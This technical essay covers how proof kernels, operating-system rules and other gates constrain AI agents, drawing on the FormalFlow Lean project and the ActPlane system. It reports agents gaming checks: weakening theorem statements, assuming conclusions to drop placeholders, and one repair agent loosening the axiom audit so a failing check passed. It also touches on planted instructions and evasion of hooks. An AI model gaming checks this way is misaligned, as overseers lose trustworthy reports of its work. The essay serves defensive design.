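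Requiring agreement also makes false blocks more likely, since one slow or faulty checker can hold up a valid proof. But when checkers disagree, developers can examine that proof and find out which program is wrong. This is how Xin and colleagues traced SafeVerify's seven rejections to the naming of private lemmas.

A second checker doesn't protect against faults elsewhere in the process. The sandbox has to be secure, and Comparator has to pass the same proof and statement to each checker. If the statement is wrong, every checker can correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

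## What a proof kernel cannot check

Before a kernel can check a theorem from a paper, someone has to translate the theorem into a formal statement. The kernel then checks whether a proof establishes that statement. It has no access to the paper, so it can't check whether the translation is right.

Popov and Rastelli wrote a Lean library for a branch of algebra that is also used in physics. In *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026), they describe the real risk in a large formalization as "a true theorem about the wrong object". For example, a definition may be weaker than the textbook's, or a trivial object may satisfy a conclusion that should require a difficult construction.

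### Statement drift

*Statement drift* is a change in a formal statement or definition that leaves the intended claim unproved even though the file still compiles. Lu and colleagues found that this drift occurred in FormalFlow when a proof was difficult. Typically, the statement gained an assumption or its conclusion became weaker.

Suppose an agent has to prove that there is always a larger prime number. It starts with the right statement and a placeholder:

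```lean
theorem larger_prime (n : Nat) :
    ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p := by
  sorry
```

After several failed attempts, it submits this:

```lean
theorem larger_prime (n : Nat)
    (h : ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p) :
    ∃ p, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p := h
```

The theorem has the same name and conclusion, and the placeholder is gone, but it now assumes `h`, which is the conclusion. Anyone who wants a prime above 100 from this theorem must first supply one. One of FormalFlow's scanners flags this kind of conclusion-shaped hypothesis, but the axiom audit can't detect it.

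In a draft of 12 April 2026, FormalFlow's main theorem assumed its own conclusion. The theorem was meant to show that if two provers usually pass the referee's test (H), then certain measurements exist that explain their answers (Q). But the draft also took Q as an input and returned it in a one-line proof that never used H. The agents had proved H → (Q → Q), which is true whatever H and Q are, instead of H → Q.

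### Three defects that compiled

**An operator defined as its own answer.** One step of the proof concerns how much a quantity varies between neighboring points. The paper takes a matrix called a Laplacian and writes it in two ways, as a compact formula and as a sum of differences between pairs of points. It then uses the fact that the two are equal. With only two points, carrying the values x and y, the equality amounts to:

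½x² + ½y² − ¼(x + y)² = ¼(x − y)²

This takes a line or two of algebra to prove. The general version takes more work, and on 27 March an agent avoided the work by defining the sum of differences to be the compact formula. In the two-point case, that would look like this:

```lean
def differenceForm (x y : Rat) : Rat :=
  x^2/2 + y^2/2 - (x + y)^2/4

theorem difference_identity (x y : Rat) :
    differenceForm x y = x^2/2 + y^2/2 - (x + y)^2/4 := rfl
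```

The proof is `rfl`, which means both sides are the same by definition. Despite its name, `differenceForm` contains no difference between x and y. The referee's test compares answers at points along a line, so a later chapter needed those differences, which this definition doesn't provide.

The defect went undetected for 29 days. On 25 April, a fix made during automated review removed the step's completion mark, and the result was described as a "vacuous tautology". In early May, agents defined the operator as an actual sum and proved the equality.

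The lemma about almost-projective measurements, described earlier, resembles the rounding rule that for every number x there is a whole number within ½ of x. If someone leaves out "within ½ of x", 1 is a correct answer for every x, including 3.9.

FormalFlow's first version left out the corresponding condition. A matrix is projective if it doesn't change when multiplied by itself. On the one-dimensional space the agent chose, a matrix is a single number, and since 1 × 1 = 1, the number 1 satisfied every condition in the statement. An automated reviewer flagged the problem the same day, but the change was merged anyway.

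The real proof has to build matrices on the original space and handle three cases, depending on how far the measurement is from being projective.

The self-improvement theorem assumed the better measurement that it should have constructed. It starts with a rough measurement that agrees fairly well with the provers' answers. The error of the better one should depend on how often the provers fail the test, not on how rough the starting measurement was.

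On 9 April, an agent added an input, `SelfImprovementBridgePackage`, to the theorem. The package contained four assumptions, one of which supplied the theorem's final conclusions. The proof took the conclusions from the package and discarded the only fact it had about the rough measurement, which was that the measurement agreed with the answers.

On 18 April, another change wrote the package's contents directly into the theorem's header. A reviewer opened an issue about that change about seven hours before it was merged. The first issue about the named package came on 10 May, 31 days after the package appeared. One reason may be that readers can see an inline assumption in the theorem itself but have to look up what a package contains, though one example of each isn't enough to confirm this.

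The repair also exposed a false assumption. Part of the construction solves an optimization problem with an unknown Z, and a draft from early May assumed that Z was always at least 1, but in the simplest case Z is ½. Lean had accepted the draft because "if Z is at least 1, then the result follows" can be true even when Z is ½, although the theorem can't be applied in that case.

All three statements were too weak for the later steps that depended on them, so someone would probably have noticed the problem eventually. The last theorem in a project has no later step that could expose a weakness. FormalFlow's main theorem has since been partly tested in this way, because Thomas Vidick used the library to complete a formal proof of MIP* = RE. A reader still has to confirm that his final theorem means what it should.

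### A placeholder count that fell too early

On 29 April 2026, FormalFlow's library contained one explicit `sorry` placeholder, in the main theorem. Anyone judging progress by the number of placeholders would have thought the proof was almost finished.

The project also kept a *blueprint*, which links each claim in the paper to its Lean version and records whether the statement and proof are complete. On the same day, 114 of its 283 target declarations were not fully formalized. Of these, 74 weren't ready to be stated or had unsettled dependencies, and 40 had a statement but no completed proof.

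The gap between the two measures arose because an agent can remove a placeholder (`sorry`) by turning the missing step into an assumption. Suppose a main theorem depends on three lemmas, and an agent has "proved" each lemma by assuming its conclusion. The only `sorry` is then in the main theorem, where the agent would have to supply the three missing results. The count is one, although three proofs are missing. If someone removes the added assumptions, each lemma needs its own `sorry` and the main theorem can use the lemmas without one, so the count rises to three.

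FormalFlow's count rose from one to ten during the May repairs for a similar reason. On 8 May, the count was still one, but the blueprint had grown to 672 target declarations, 292 of them unfinished. That day, the project rejected a change that would have brought the count to zero by adding two unproved assumptions to the main theorem. From 11 May, standing instructions required agents to restore the paper's statements even if that reintroduced a `sorry`.

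The blueprint was a better measure, but agents helped maintain it, and it could also be wrong. It listed the Laplacian step as complete until the April review. On 20 May, the number of unfinished declarations rose from 5 to 26 as statements were revised. Rewarding a falling count on either measure gives agents a reason to hide unfinished work.

### Whether a hard gate moves errors elsewhere

FormalFlow's history seems to support a more general argument about gates. A gate checks work against a specification, which omits part of what its author intended. An agent is driven to pass the gate, so when the intended method is difficult, it will tend to find another that the specification doesn't rule out. Errors will then collect in the parts the specification doesn't cover.

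It is certainly true that a proof kernel tests only a specification, since it checks the formal statement and nothing else.

How much the specification omits depends on who wrote it. Kan and colleagues claim that "trust is free" in theorem proving because the kernel rejects anything incorrect. This is nearly right for most of Aria's experiments, since human experts had already written the statements. But even in those experiments, the agent could edit the file that held the statements, so a sound kernel was necessary but not sufficient. Aria's harness therefore also checks for dropped or altered target lemmas.

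The claim is weaker for Aria's work on an unfinished Lean version of Iris, where it proved all 72 lemmas in three files that had not yet been ported. The corresponding Coq files contain 49 lemmas, so the Lean statements aren't a one-to-one copy. Lean's acceptance of the proofs doesn't establish that the 72 statements express the same mathematics as the original 49. The kernel left even more unchecked in FormalFlow, where agents wrote most of the statements and definitions.

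Some evidence supports the premise that agents are driven to pass the gate. A FormalFlow session ended only when its target compiled without placeholders or unapproved axioms, or when it ran out of attempts. Lu and colleagues report that agents facing new obstacles found new ways to satisfy local checks without completing the intended mathematics. The rejected change of 8 May fits this description.

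However, some wrong statements were ordinary mistakes that pressure from a gate isn't needed to explain. An early version placed both provers' measurements on the same half of a shared system, as if the provers weren't separated. Another followed the paper's wording literally and couldn't be true, because it required measurements whose probabilities add up to one while preserving probabilities that add up to less.

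A proof kernel can increase the share of errors that are in theorem statements without increasing the number of wrong statements. Suppose agents submit 100 faulty theorems, 80 with an invalid proof and 20 with the wrong statement. The kernel rejects the 80, so all the remaining errors are in the statements, but there are still only 20. If the agents respond to the rejections by weakening ten more statements, the number of wrong statements rises to 30. Only in this second case has the kernel moved errors into the statements, and it has still reduced the total from 100 to 30.

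FormalFlow's record clearly supports the weaker version, that the errors left after kernel checking are in statements and definitions, but its support for the stronger version is less clear. The project added its axiom audit on 16 April, after all three defects had appeared, so the audit can't have caused them. The earlier practice of treating a task as finished when its theorem compiled may have caused them. To find out, someone would have to run the same project without that criterion and count the wrong statements.

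The project had been using a classical theorem with a `sorry` in place of its proof, which the audit would reject. The change that introduced the audit turned this theorem into an explicit hypothesis, which the audit accepts. The new version stated the assumption openly, and the final main theorem doesn't rely on it. But an agent could make the same edit to hide a gap, and the audit would accept that too.

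A team that adopts a kernel gate should expect most of its remaining errors to be in the statements being proved, and should focus its reviewers there. These limits are not a reason to remove the gate.

### Keeping the statement out of the agent's reach

The most direct protection against drift is to store the intended statement where the agent can't edit it and compare the finished theorem with that copy. Comparator does this for Lean. Aria's check on its target lemmas has the same purpose.

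A *snapshot* saves a statement at a particular moment. *MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents for research mathematics whose storage is suitable for snapshots. Each agent can write only in its own directory, and file permissions stop later agents from changing what earlier ones produced. The system can also store a hash of each file. If one agent writes a formal statement and another has to prove it, the second can read the saved statement but can't weaken it.

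A snapshot has to include the definitions as well as the theorem. In the Laplacian example above, the correct definition of `differenceForm` is `(x - y)^2/4`. The text of `difference_identity` is the same with either definition, so a snapshot of the theorem alone wouldn't reveal the change.

A snapshot also preserves any mistake made before it was taken. FormalFlow's team exported its standalone target statement from the library in July, after the proof was finished. Comparing the library with that file can reveal later drift, but not drift from before the export. A target written by a mathematician before the agents started would give stronger protection.

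Sometimes, though, the original statement is wrong and has to change. The theorem that FormalFlow formalized has a parameter k, which the paper allowed to be zero when the polynomials have degree zero. In that case the theorem's error bound is also zero, so the polynomials must match the provers' answers exactly. But a polynomial of degree zero has the same value everywhere, so it can't match provers who answer 0 at one point and 1 at another. The printed theorem is therefore false, and the formal version adds the condition `0 < k`.

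A program comparing the new statement with a snapshot would find an added hypothesis, just as it would in `larger_prime`, but someone has to decide whether the hypothesis corrects the statement, as `0 < k` does, or assumes the conclusion. FormalFlow's agents recorded suspected discrepancies in *gap notes*, which described the paper's claim, the obstacle and its consequences for later results. Human supervisors then decided whether to correct the paper or repair the Lean version. Of the 25 notes, nine involved no discrepancy, thirteen led to repairs in the formalization and three led to corrected theorem statements.

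### Comparing the statement with the source

Most of FormalFlow's comparisons with the paper took place in code review. Lu and colleagues classified 55% of the project's 21,651 review entries as concerning mathematics and agreement with the paper. In one finding, a condition that should have held on average over all the referee's questions was averaged in Lean over a single default question, so provers could satisfy it while failing on almost all the others.

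The 55% figure is approximate. GPT-5.4 summarized each entry, and a program then assigned categories by matching keywords. Changing how the program broke ties reduced the share to 45%. In a separate trial on comments that opened a discussion, other models put 37% in this category, compared with 57% for the keyword program. At least 17,032 of the entries came from bot accounts, so the figure also doesn't measure human attention.

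People concentrated on the most important statements. On 9 and 10 May, one of the original paper's authors compared nine Lean statements with the paper, starting from the main theorem, and opened an issue for each discrepancy. At the end of the project, one of the paper's authors audited the top-level theorem and, with the team, reviewed the definitions it depends on, down to Lean's basic concepts. This is much less work than reading 126,367 lines, because the kernel has already checked the proofs, but it requires someone who knows the mathematics and enough Lean to recognize a wrong definition.

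Popov and Rastelli make the comparison easier to repeat. Their companion book prints each Lean statement beside the textbook version, explains every convention and hypothesis, and records whether the Lean statement is the same, stronger or weaker. A script checks that each quoted statement still occurs in the library's source, but readers have to judge whether the two statements agree. Each chapter has one referee for clarity and another for fidelity, and an AI reviewer and human readers audit the main results before release. The book has 2,807 pages, and a shorter version with only the main statements has 258.

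They also test for *vacuous* theorems, which are true only because nothing satisfies their assumptions. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is an example, since there are no such primes. After a report from an outside reviewer, they listed the types proved empty in the library and flagged 97 declarations whose assumptions mention one. None of these was a main result. For six of the main theorems, they gave a concrete example that satisfies every assumption.

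An example that satisfies a theorem's assumptions shows that the theorem applies to something, but not that its conclusion is strong enough. FormalFlow's faulty rounding lemma would have passed a check for such an example, because many measurements satisfied its assumptions. To catch the defect, a reviewer had to notice that the conclusion no longer mentioned the original measurement.

Careful readers can also miss differences that the kernel detects. Popov and Rastelli wanted to use another library's theorem about the Monster, a large symmetry group. They copied that library's definitions, changing only names, and assumed the theorem, planning to supply it from the other library later. But Lean treats two separately declared structures as different types even if their text is identical, so the other library's theorem couldn't have proved the assumption as written. They fixed this by building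 on the original definitions, and the kernel then accepted the theorem.

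## What makes a gate hard to avoid

A gate can fail even when it checks the right thing. Another action may have the blocked effect without going through the gate, or somebody may change the gate so that it allows what it used to block. Computer security has had a standard way to describe these failures since the early 1970s.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted to process classified and unclassified information on the same computers at the same time. According to Digital Guardian's *A Tribute to a Change Agent*, it commissioned a civilian contractor, James Anderson, to develop security standards for such systems. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, introduced the *reference monitor*, a component that decides whether a program may use each file, device or other resource it asks for. The monitor has to meet three requirements:

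1. It is always invoked, so no program can reach a resource without passing it.
2. It can't be tampered with, so the programs it controls can't change it or its rules.
3. It is small enough for people to verify that it works.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) turned the first requirement into a general design principle called *complete mediation*, under which the system must check every access to every object for authority. Even a careful check doesn't meet this standard if it happens only at the start of a session.

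A gate by definition meets the first requirement for the effect it controls. The other two determine whether it is still a gate after an agent has worked alongside it for a month, and whether anyone has good reason to trust it.

| Mechanism | Always invoked? | Safe from tampering by the agent? | Small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions file | No, the model may not follow it | Only if the agent can't edit the file | The text is short, but nobody can verify the model that applies it |
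| Tool-call hook | For matching calls, but not for everything those calls set off | Only if the script and settings are out of the agent's reach | The script often is, the harness isn't |
| CI check required for merging | Yes, if the repository allows no other way to merge and the check covers the changed files | Only if its definition comes from a protected copy | Depends on the tool it runs |
| Operating-system rule | Yes, for the kinds of operation it covers | Yes, if a privileged process loads it and the agent has no administrator rights | The rule is, but it relies on the whole operating-system kernel |
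| Proof kernel | Yes, if a checker replays the finished proof | Yes, if the final check runs where the agent can't reach it | Closest of the five, and other people can write a second one |

How hard it is to avoid an instructions file, a hook or a CI check depends heavily on where the team keeps the files that define it. A CI check that is hard to avoid in one repository can be easy to edit in another.

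### What the operating system can see

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces rules on agents from inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. One example is a common instruction in software projects to run the tests before *committing* (recording a change in the repository's history).

Suppose an agent runs `make release`, which carries out the steps listed in a project file, including `git commit`. A hook on the shell tool receives the text `make release`, which doesn't include the commit command. The operating-system kernel receives a request whenever one program starts another, so it also receives one for `git commit`.

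In ActPlane's policy language, the rule for a project that tests its Python code with a program called pytest could be:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule commit-needs-tests:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
    since write "**/*.py"
  because "Test the whole project with pytest, then commit."
```

The first line attaches the label `AGENT` to the running Claude Code program. Any program that Claude Code starts inherits the label, and so does any program started by a labelled one. The rule stops a labelled program from running `git commit` unless pytest has finished successfully since the last change to a Python file. The final line is the message for the agent.

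Here is how the rule would apply during a short session:

| What happens | Have the current files passed? | Result of a `git commit` at this point |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits `server.py` | No | Stopped |
| It runs the tests, and one fails | No | Stopped |
| It corrects `server.py` | No | Stopped |
| It runs the tests, and they pass | Yes | Allowed |
| It edits `server.py` again | No | Stopped |

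The command is the same in every row, so a check of the command alone couldn't enforce this rule. ActPlane has to track which tests ran, how they ended and what has changed since.

With `kill`, ActPlane ends the program just after the forbidden operation. That should be early enough to stop a commit, because Git has to start before it can record anything, but it would be too late to stop a file deletion. `block` refuses the operation before it happens, and another of the paper's examples uses it to protect a folder of stored data from deletion. Strictly speaking, only `block` gates the operation that the rule names. The third response, `notify`, lets the operation go ahead and sends the agent a message.

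Labels can also follow data. If a program reads a file of passwords, it acquires that file's label, and a rule can then forbid anything with the label from connecting to an outside address. The label means that the program may have the passwords, not that it is sending them, so the rule would also block a program that has read the file and then tries to download something unrelated.

The rule's message tells the agent to test the whole project, but any successful run of pytest satisfies the rule, even one that tests a single file. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rule naming a particular program doesn't cover other software that does the same job.

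### From an instruction to a rule in the kernel

Zheng and colleagues collected the instruction files of 64 popular software projects to find out how many instructions could become rules of this kind. The files contained 2,116 statements, of which 1,361 required an action, prohibited one, or allowed one only under some condition. ActPlane can in principle enforce 607 of those 1,361, or 45%. Most of the others concern the contents of files, which ordinary code checkers handle better, or the agent's reasoning and style, which the operating system can't observe.

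Few of the instructions can be enforced as written. For example, "Run the full test suite" doesn't specify which command to run. Among the instructions that concern files, commands or other observable behavior, 26% contained everything a rule would need, 64% depended on facts about the project, and 9% depended on the current task, such as whether the user had given approval.

ActPlane therefore has an agent write the rules. In the study, a coding agent running GPT-5.5 read each of the 607 instructions along with the project and a description of the policy language. All 607 translations compiled, two of them on the second attempt, and each translation cost about three cents. Compiling shows only that a rule follows the language's grammar, so two other agents checked every translation against its instruction, and people reviewed 100 of them.

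About two-thirds of the resulting clauses use `notify`, 29% use `block` and 5% use `kill`. Most of ActPlane's enforcement in this collection is therefore closer to a report-only hook than to a gate.

The compiler turns the rules into a compact table, which ActPlane loads into the kernel with *eBPF*, a Linux feature for running small programs there. The engine stores 64 bits for each process, file and network address to record its labels. When one program starts another or reads a file, the engine combines the two sets of bits in a single machine operation. At each event, it compares the labels with the table and reports the number of any rule that matches. Software outside the kernel looks up the message for that number and writes it to a file, and a hook in the harness passes the message to the model.

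### What ActPlane caught and missed

For the main evaluation, Zheng and colleagues chose 38 rules from 15 projects and had a model write five records of agent work for each rule. Two records complied with the rule, and one of those was designed to look like a violation. In the other three, the agent broke the rule directly through a tool call, through a script, or through a file that appeared harmless. An agent then continued from each record for up to five steps, and a judge model decided whether the enforcement had worked.

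The evaluation compared ActPlane with three systems that examine tool calls: a language model that reviews each call, a set of text patterns, and FIDES, which tracks how data moves between tools. It also tested ActPlane without its explanatory messages.

| System | Violations handled correctly, of 114 | Compliant cases left alone, of 76 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reviewing each call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
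| Text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without messages | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

All the systems did about equally well when the agent broke a rule directly through a tool call. When the violation came from a file that looked harmless, the three that examine only tool calls caught almost nothing. This supports the argument for checking in the operating system, but the size of ActPlane's lead depends on the mix of cases. Two-thirds of the violations were indirect by design, and the study doesn't show how often real agents break rules that way.

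ActPlane scored low without messages partly because the judge counted a violation as handled only if the agent learned of it and could try to comply. ActPlane detected about three-quarters of the violations with or without messages. In the detected cases, the agent went on to comply 98% of the time when it received an explanation and 31% when it received only a generic refusal. The explanation helps the agent continue correctly, but these figures don't measure how many forbidden actions took effect.

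ActPlane also made mistakes in 18 of the 76 compliant cases (24%), and overly broad rules caused 17 of them. Since many of the cases were deliberately borderline, the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. The version without messages made only one such mistake, probably because a `notify` rule has no visible effect if it can't deliver its notice.

Zheng and colleagues then showed the rule-writing agent the 28 violations that ActPlane had not handled and let it revise the rules once. The revised rules handled 26 of the 28, which shows that the rules are easy to repair after a known failure. The team tested the revised rules only on those 28 cases, so we don't know whether they would catch new violations or block more legitimate work.

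A second test gave an agent 361 workplace tasks with unsafe instructions, such as exposing a password or wiping a configuration. Without enforcement, the agent followed the unsafe instructions in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these (74%), using rules that another agent had written from the task description alone. The descriptions often named the files or commands involved, which made the rules easier to write than rules for unforeseen dangers. ActPlane also intervened on 16% of the tasks that were safe without it.

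A gate that is always invoked can still miss harm outside what it checks, as happened in the 28 unsafe tasks ActPlane missed. In some, the harm was in a chat message or the contents of a file. In others, the effect took place inside a separate service, such as a database, that ActPlane didn't monitor. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap, in which a malicious instruction planted in a tool's result is ordinary data to the operating system and breaks none of its rules. The paper proposes adding checks on what enters the model's context and memory, with operating-system rules as a backstop.

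The slowdown is small. With 32 rules loaded, a replay of an agent's tool calls took 1.9% longer. Building the Linux kernel, which constantly starts programs and opens files, took 6.5% longer, and the overhead stayed below 8.4% with 100 rules. At 100 rules, the time to open a file rose from 0.58 to 13.4 microseconds, but a single model response takes several seconds. No rule was broken in the measured runs.

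### Taking away the ability

All of these systems permit or block an action when the agent attempts it. An operator can instead remove the agent's means of carrying out the action.

A hook could enforce the rule "do not delete anything from the production database" by looking for deletion commands, but its author would have to think of every form they can take. If the operator instead gives the agent a read-only database account, the database rejects a deletion however the agent requests it, whether through a tool, a script or a program it wrote itself. If the agent doesn't need the data, the operator can leave out the account.

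The database server still checks the account's rights on every request, but that check sits directly in front of the data, runs on a machine the agent doesn't control, and existed long before the agent did. A missing credential is therefore usually a stronger safeguard than a rule about commands.

Leaving out a tool is weaker, because it removes an ability only if the agent's other tools don't provide it. A shell provides many abilities, so an agent that can run shell commands can delete files even without a tool for deleting them.

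The same approach can restrict network access. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) treats instructions in a prompt as advisory and proposes running a coding agent in a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system. All the machine's traffic passes through a proxy program, which relays requests only to a short list of trusted sites. An agent that misreads its instructions, or follows instructions planted in a web page, still can't contact a site that isn't listed.

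A second proxy in the design relays every message between the agent and the model and uses a classifier to look for planted instructions, but the classifier can misjudge messages. The list of sites settles whether a destination is permitted, but it can't establish whether the contents of a permitted request are acceptable.

Winninger presents the isolation as a design sketch made of small prototypes and reports no test of it. He recommends replacing his virtual machine and network parts with OpenShell, a more mature system from NVIDIA.

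Removing an ability also prevents its legitimate uses. An agent that can't reach an unlisted site can't download a code library from that site, even if the task requires it. Somebody has to add the site to the list, and if the agent can do that itself, the restriction becomes advisory.

Operators also need to confirm that a restriction is in place. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let its models reach three real organizations.

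### Permission lists and approval prompts

A *permission list* specifies which calls the harness should run, refuse or ask about. Excluding a whole tool has the same effect as not providing it. A list that matches patterns in shell commands checks the text of the command and has the same limits as a hook.

Most agents could probably do their work with far fewer permissions than they have. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 210 test tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and office work, and recorded which tools each agent in a task was allowed to use. On average, a task had about 55 agent-tool pairs, of which 8.5 were useful, 27.9 were forbidden and 18.7 were unnecessary. A strict list could therefore have withheld about 46 of the 55 without hindering the work.

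A list of allowed tools wouldn't have prevented most of the violations Liu and colleagues found when they ran the tasks, which involved access to the wrong resources or information passed to the wrong agent. For example, an agent that handles refunds needs the tool that opens customer records, but a list of tools doesn't restrict it to the record of the customer who asked. That restriction requires a permission on the record itself, and the permission changes with each task.

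With an *approval prompt*, a person checks the call. The prompt gates that call if the harness can't run it without an answer. A person can judge things that no script could, such as whether an email is tactful, but normally sees the same text a hook would receive. Someone who approves `make release` approves everything it starts, including a commit they may not know about.

The number of prompts also matters. If an agent asks for approval 200 times in a run and the person spends ten seconds on each request, they will spend 33 minutes reading mostly harmless requests, and few people will read carefully for that long. It makes more sense to remove the abilities the agent doesn't need, let it do reversible things freely, and have it ask for approval only for the few actions that are hard to undo.

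### The agent that edited the audit

Anderson's second requirement is the easiest to overlook when an agent works on the same files that define its checks. On 20 May 2026, FormalFlow's self-improvement theorem depended on a helper lemma that contained a `sorry`, so the axiom audit correctly failed.

FormalFlow responds to some failed checks by starting a repair agent on the proposed change. In one repair session, the agent added `sorry` to two of the audit's lists of expected axioms. The check would then pass because the theorem matched its list, although the proof was no more complete.

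Lu and colleagues report that an audit detected the edit 14 minutes later. The project then restored both lists, proved the helper lemma, and merged the change the same day under the original, strict check. The loosened version never reached the main branch. This is the project's only recorded case of an agent relaxing the lists.

The agent had to make a failing check pass, and it could edit both the proof and the definition of the check, so it didn't need to defeat Lean's kernel or find a bug in the audit. Nothing in the record suggests that it meant to deceive anyone. The audit blocked unfinished proofs only as long as nobody changed its lists. In this case a separate audit, not the gate itself, caught the loosened check and kept it out.

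FormalFlow's automated reviewers don't have this weakness, because they load their instructions from the protected main branch.

The axiom lists could work the same way. If continuous integration had taken the expected axioms from the main branch, the edit of 20 May would have had no effect on the result. But the lists also have to change for good reasons, since each new monitored theorem needs an entry. One solution is to let agents add theorems to the audit but require a person to approve any new axiom.

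ActPlane builds a similar asymmetry into the system. A privileged process loads the operator's rules before the agent starts. While it works, the agent can add rules for itself and for any agents it starts, but a checker inside the kernel rejects a change that would remove or weaken an inherited rule. In the paper's notation, the policy of a domain D (a program and everything it starts) is:

policy(D) = policy(parent(D)) + local(D)

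An agent that makes a mistake or is controlled by an attacker can at worst remove the restrictions it added itself. Zheng and colleagues exclude attacks on the kernel and on the privilege needed to load eBPF programs, so this guarantee doesn't apply to an agent with full administrator rights.

Zou and colleagues see the same weakness in commercial products that supervise agents. Many of these products run in the same process as the agent's software, so they share its memory and permissions. One example they cite is the Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft describes as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". A hook that runs as a separate script is better isolated, but the agent may still be able to edit the script.

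A protected copy can still change. FormalFlow merged 74 changes to its agent instructions, review prompts and automated checks between mid-April and mid-May. Each change went through the usual review, but agents did most of the reviewing. A series of small changes could make the review more lenient even if each one is reasonable on its own. A person should at least read the changes that affect what the checks accept.

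An unreliable check is more tempting to loosen. From mid-May to mid-July, three of FormalFlow's blocking audit jobs ran 4,113 times on proposed changes and failed 49 times. Timeouts, failed code downloads and similar faults caused 42 of those failures, and only seven came from the rules themselves. An agent told to fix a failing check would usually have found nothing wrong with the work. The right response to such faults is to rerun the check, and an operator can have ordinary software do that before involving an agent.

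### How much has to be verified

ActPlane's in-kernel engine is about 1,800 lines of C, which a specialist could read in a few days. It depends on the rest of the Linux kernel, which is too large for one person to read, but many other users look for faults in that code.

Zheng and colleagues exclude their compiler, a further 3,200 lines, from the components an operator has to trust, arguing that a bug there could weaken only the agent's own rules. This seems too generous, because the same compiler translates the operator's rules before the agent starts, and a mistranslated rule would be loaded with full authority. Lean avoids the equivalent problem because its kernel checks the finished proof, whatever produced it. ActPlane has no comparable check that the table in the kernel matches the rule as written.

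The rules, which caused nearly all the mistaken interventions in the evaluation, also need review. About three-quarters of them have no more than two clauses, so a maintainer could review a project's full set in an afternoon.

For larger software, how the code is organized may matter as much as its length. Winninger put 11 backdoors into a Python program of about 500 lines and had a small language model look for them one function at a time. The model found six in an ordinary version of the program. It found nine in a version with strict types, enforced conventions and each module's rules written beside its code, and ten in that version when it also had a simple tool for looking up documentation.

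Winninger calls the experiment preliminary, and it is weak evidence for a general conclusion. It used one small program, and an earlier trial with a different prompt gave the opposite result. In that trial, four of eight backdoors were found in the strict version and five of eight in the ordinary one.

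## Which rules a machine check can enforce

A gate can't enforce some rules, even if no agent can bypass or alter it. A check that runs while the agent works can use only the steps taken so far, and for some rules those steps aren't enough to determine whether the agent complies. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out the limit on what a monitor can enforce when it observes a single run of a program and can only stop that run. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way.

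### Safety properties

A *run* is the sequence of steps an agent takes, σ = s₁s₂s₃…, which may end or go on forever. A *property* is a rule that each run satisfies or breaks regardless of what happens in other runs. We can treat it as the set P of all runs that satisfy it. An agent obeys the rule if every run it could produce is in P.

A *safety property* is a property that a run can break only at a definite point, after which nothing repairs the violation. Write σ[..i] for the first i steps of σ. Then P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some i such that

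σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every continuation τ.

"Never delete the production database" is a safety property, because restoring a backup doesn't remove the deletion from the run. "Never put a space in a file name" is also a safety property, since the term has nothing to do with danger.

Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor observes one run, so its verdict can't depend on what the agent would have done in another. The rule must therefore be a property.
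2. To prevent a violation, the monitor has to stop the run after some finite number of steps, i.
3. At that moment it has only σ[..i] to go on. If some continuation would have satisfied the rule, the monitor has stopped an agent that could still have complied. To avoid this, it must stop a run only when no continuation satisfies the rule, which is the condition in the definition.

Schneider draws such rules as *security automata*, diagrams of states and permitted steps. His first example forbids sending a message after reading a file. Two states are also enough for "no commit before the tests pass":

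```
                    tests pass
start --> UNTESTED -------------> TESTED
          (any other step         (any step
           except commit)          at all)
```

The steps in brackets leave the state unchanged. `UNTESTED` has no arrow for a commit, so the monitor stops an agent that tries to commit in that state. Passing the tests afterwards wouldn't help, because the commit would still have come first. Adding an arrow back to `UNTESTED` for any change to a source file would give the stricter rule that ActPlane enforced.

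A hook usually blocks the commit and lets the agent continue. According to Schneider, allowing a monitor to do this doesn't enlarge the set of rules it can enforce. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) finds the same limit for gates on agents' tool calls, provided the gate's queries about each call return correct answers.

The state can include numbers, such as a running total of the day's payments. To enforce a daily limit of $500, a gate blocks any payment that would push the total over $500. After two payments of $200 each, it blocks a third of $150, even though a check of each payment alone would allow it.

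*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule, a limit on how much of a calendar an agent could disclose in total. With no guard, an agent running Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every step was permitted. A guard that compared each step with the agent's stated purpose left 20 violations. A guard that tracked the total disclosed left none and blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs.

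### Rules that no finite run breaks

"The agent eventually reports every failure" is a *liveness property* rather than a safety property, because every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it. If a test failed fifty steps ago and the agent hasn't mentioned it, the agent could still report it at the next step, and stopping the agent now would guarantee that it never does.

The usual remedy is to add a deadline. An agent violates "Report each failure within 20 steps" at a definite step, so a monitor can enforce the rule, though it will also stop an agent that would have reported at step 25. The deadline has to count steps, not seconds, because, as Schneider points out, a monitor can't stop time from passing. An agent that hangs for an hour breaks a one-hour deadline without taking any step the monitor could refuse.

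Even then, the report may never come, because an agent that stops working after five steps hasn't missed the deadline. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until the customer gets the service, but it can't make the seller provide it. An operator can get closer to guaranteeing the report by tying the deadline to something the agent needs, as in "no submission until the report lists every failed test". The agent can still abandon the task, but it can't get the work accepted without the report.

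Many required actions already have a deadline of this kind, which matters because most of the failures in the Harness-IF benchmark were omissions. For example, "Read a file before editing it" is already a safety property.

### Rules that compare runs

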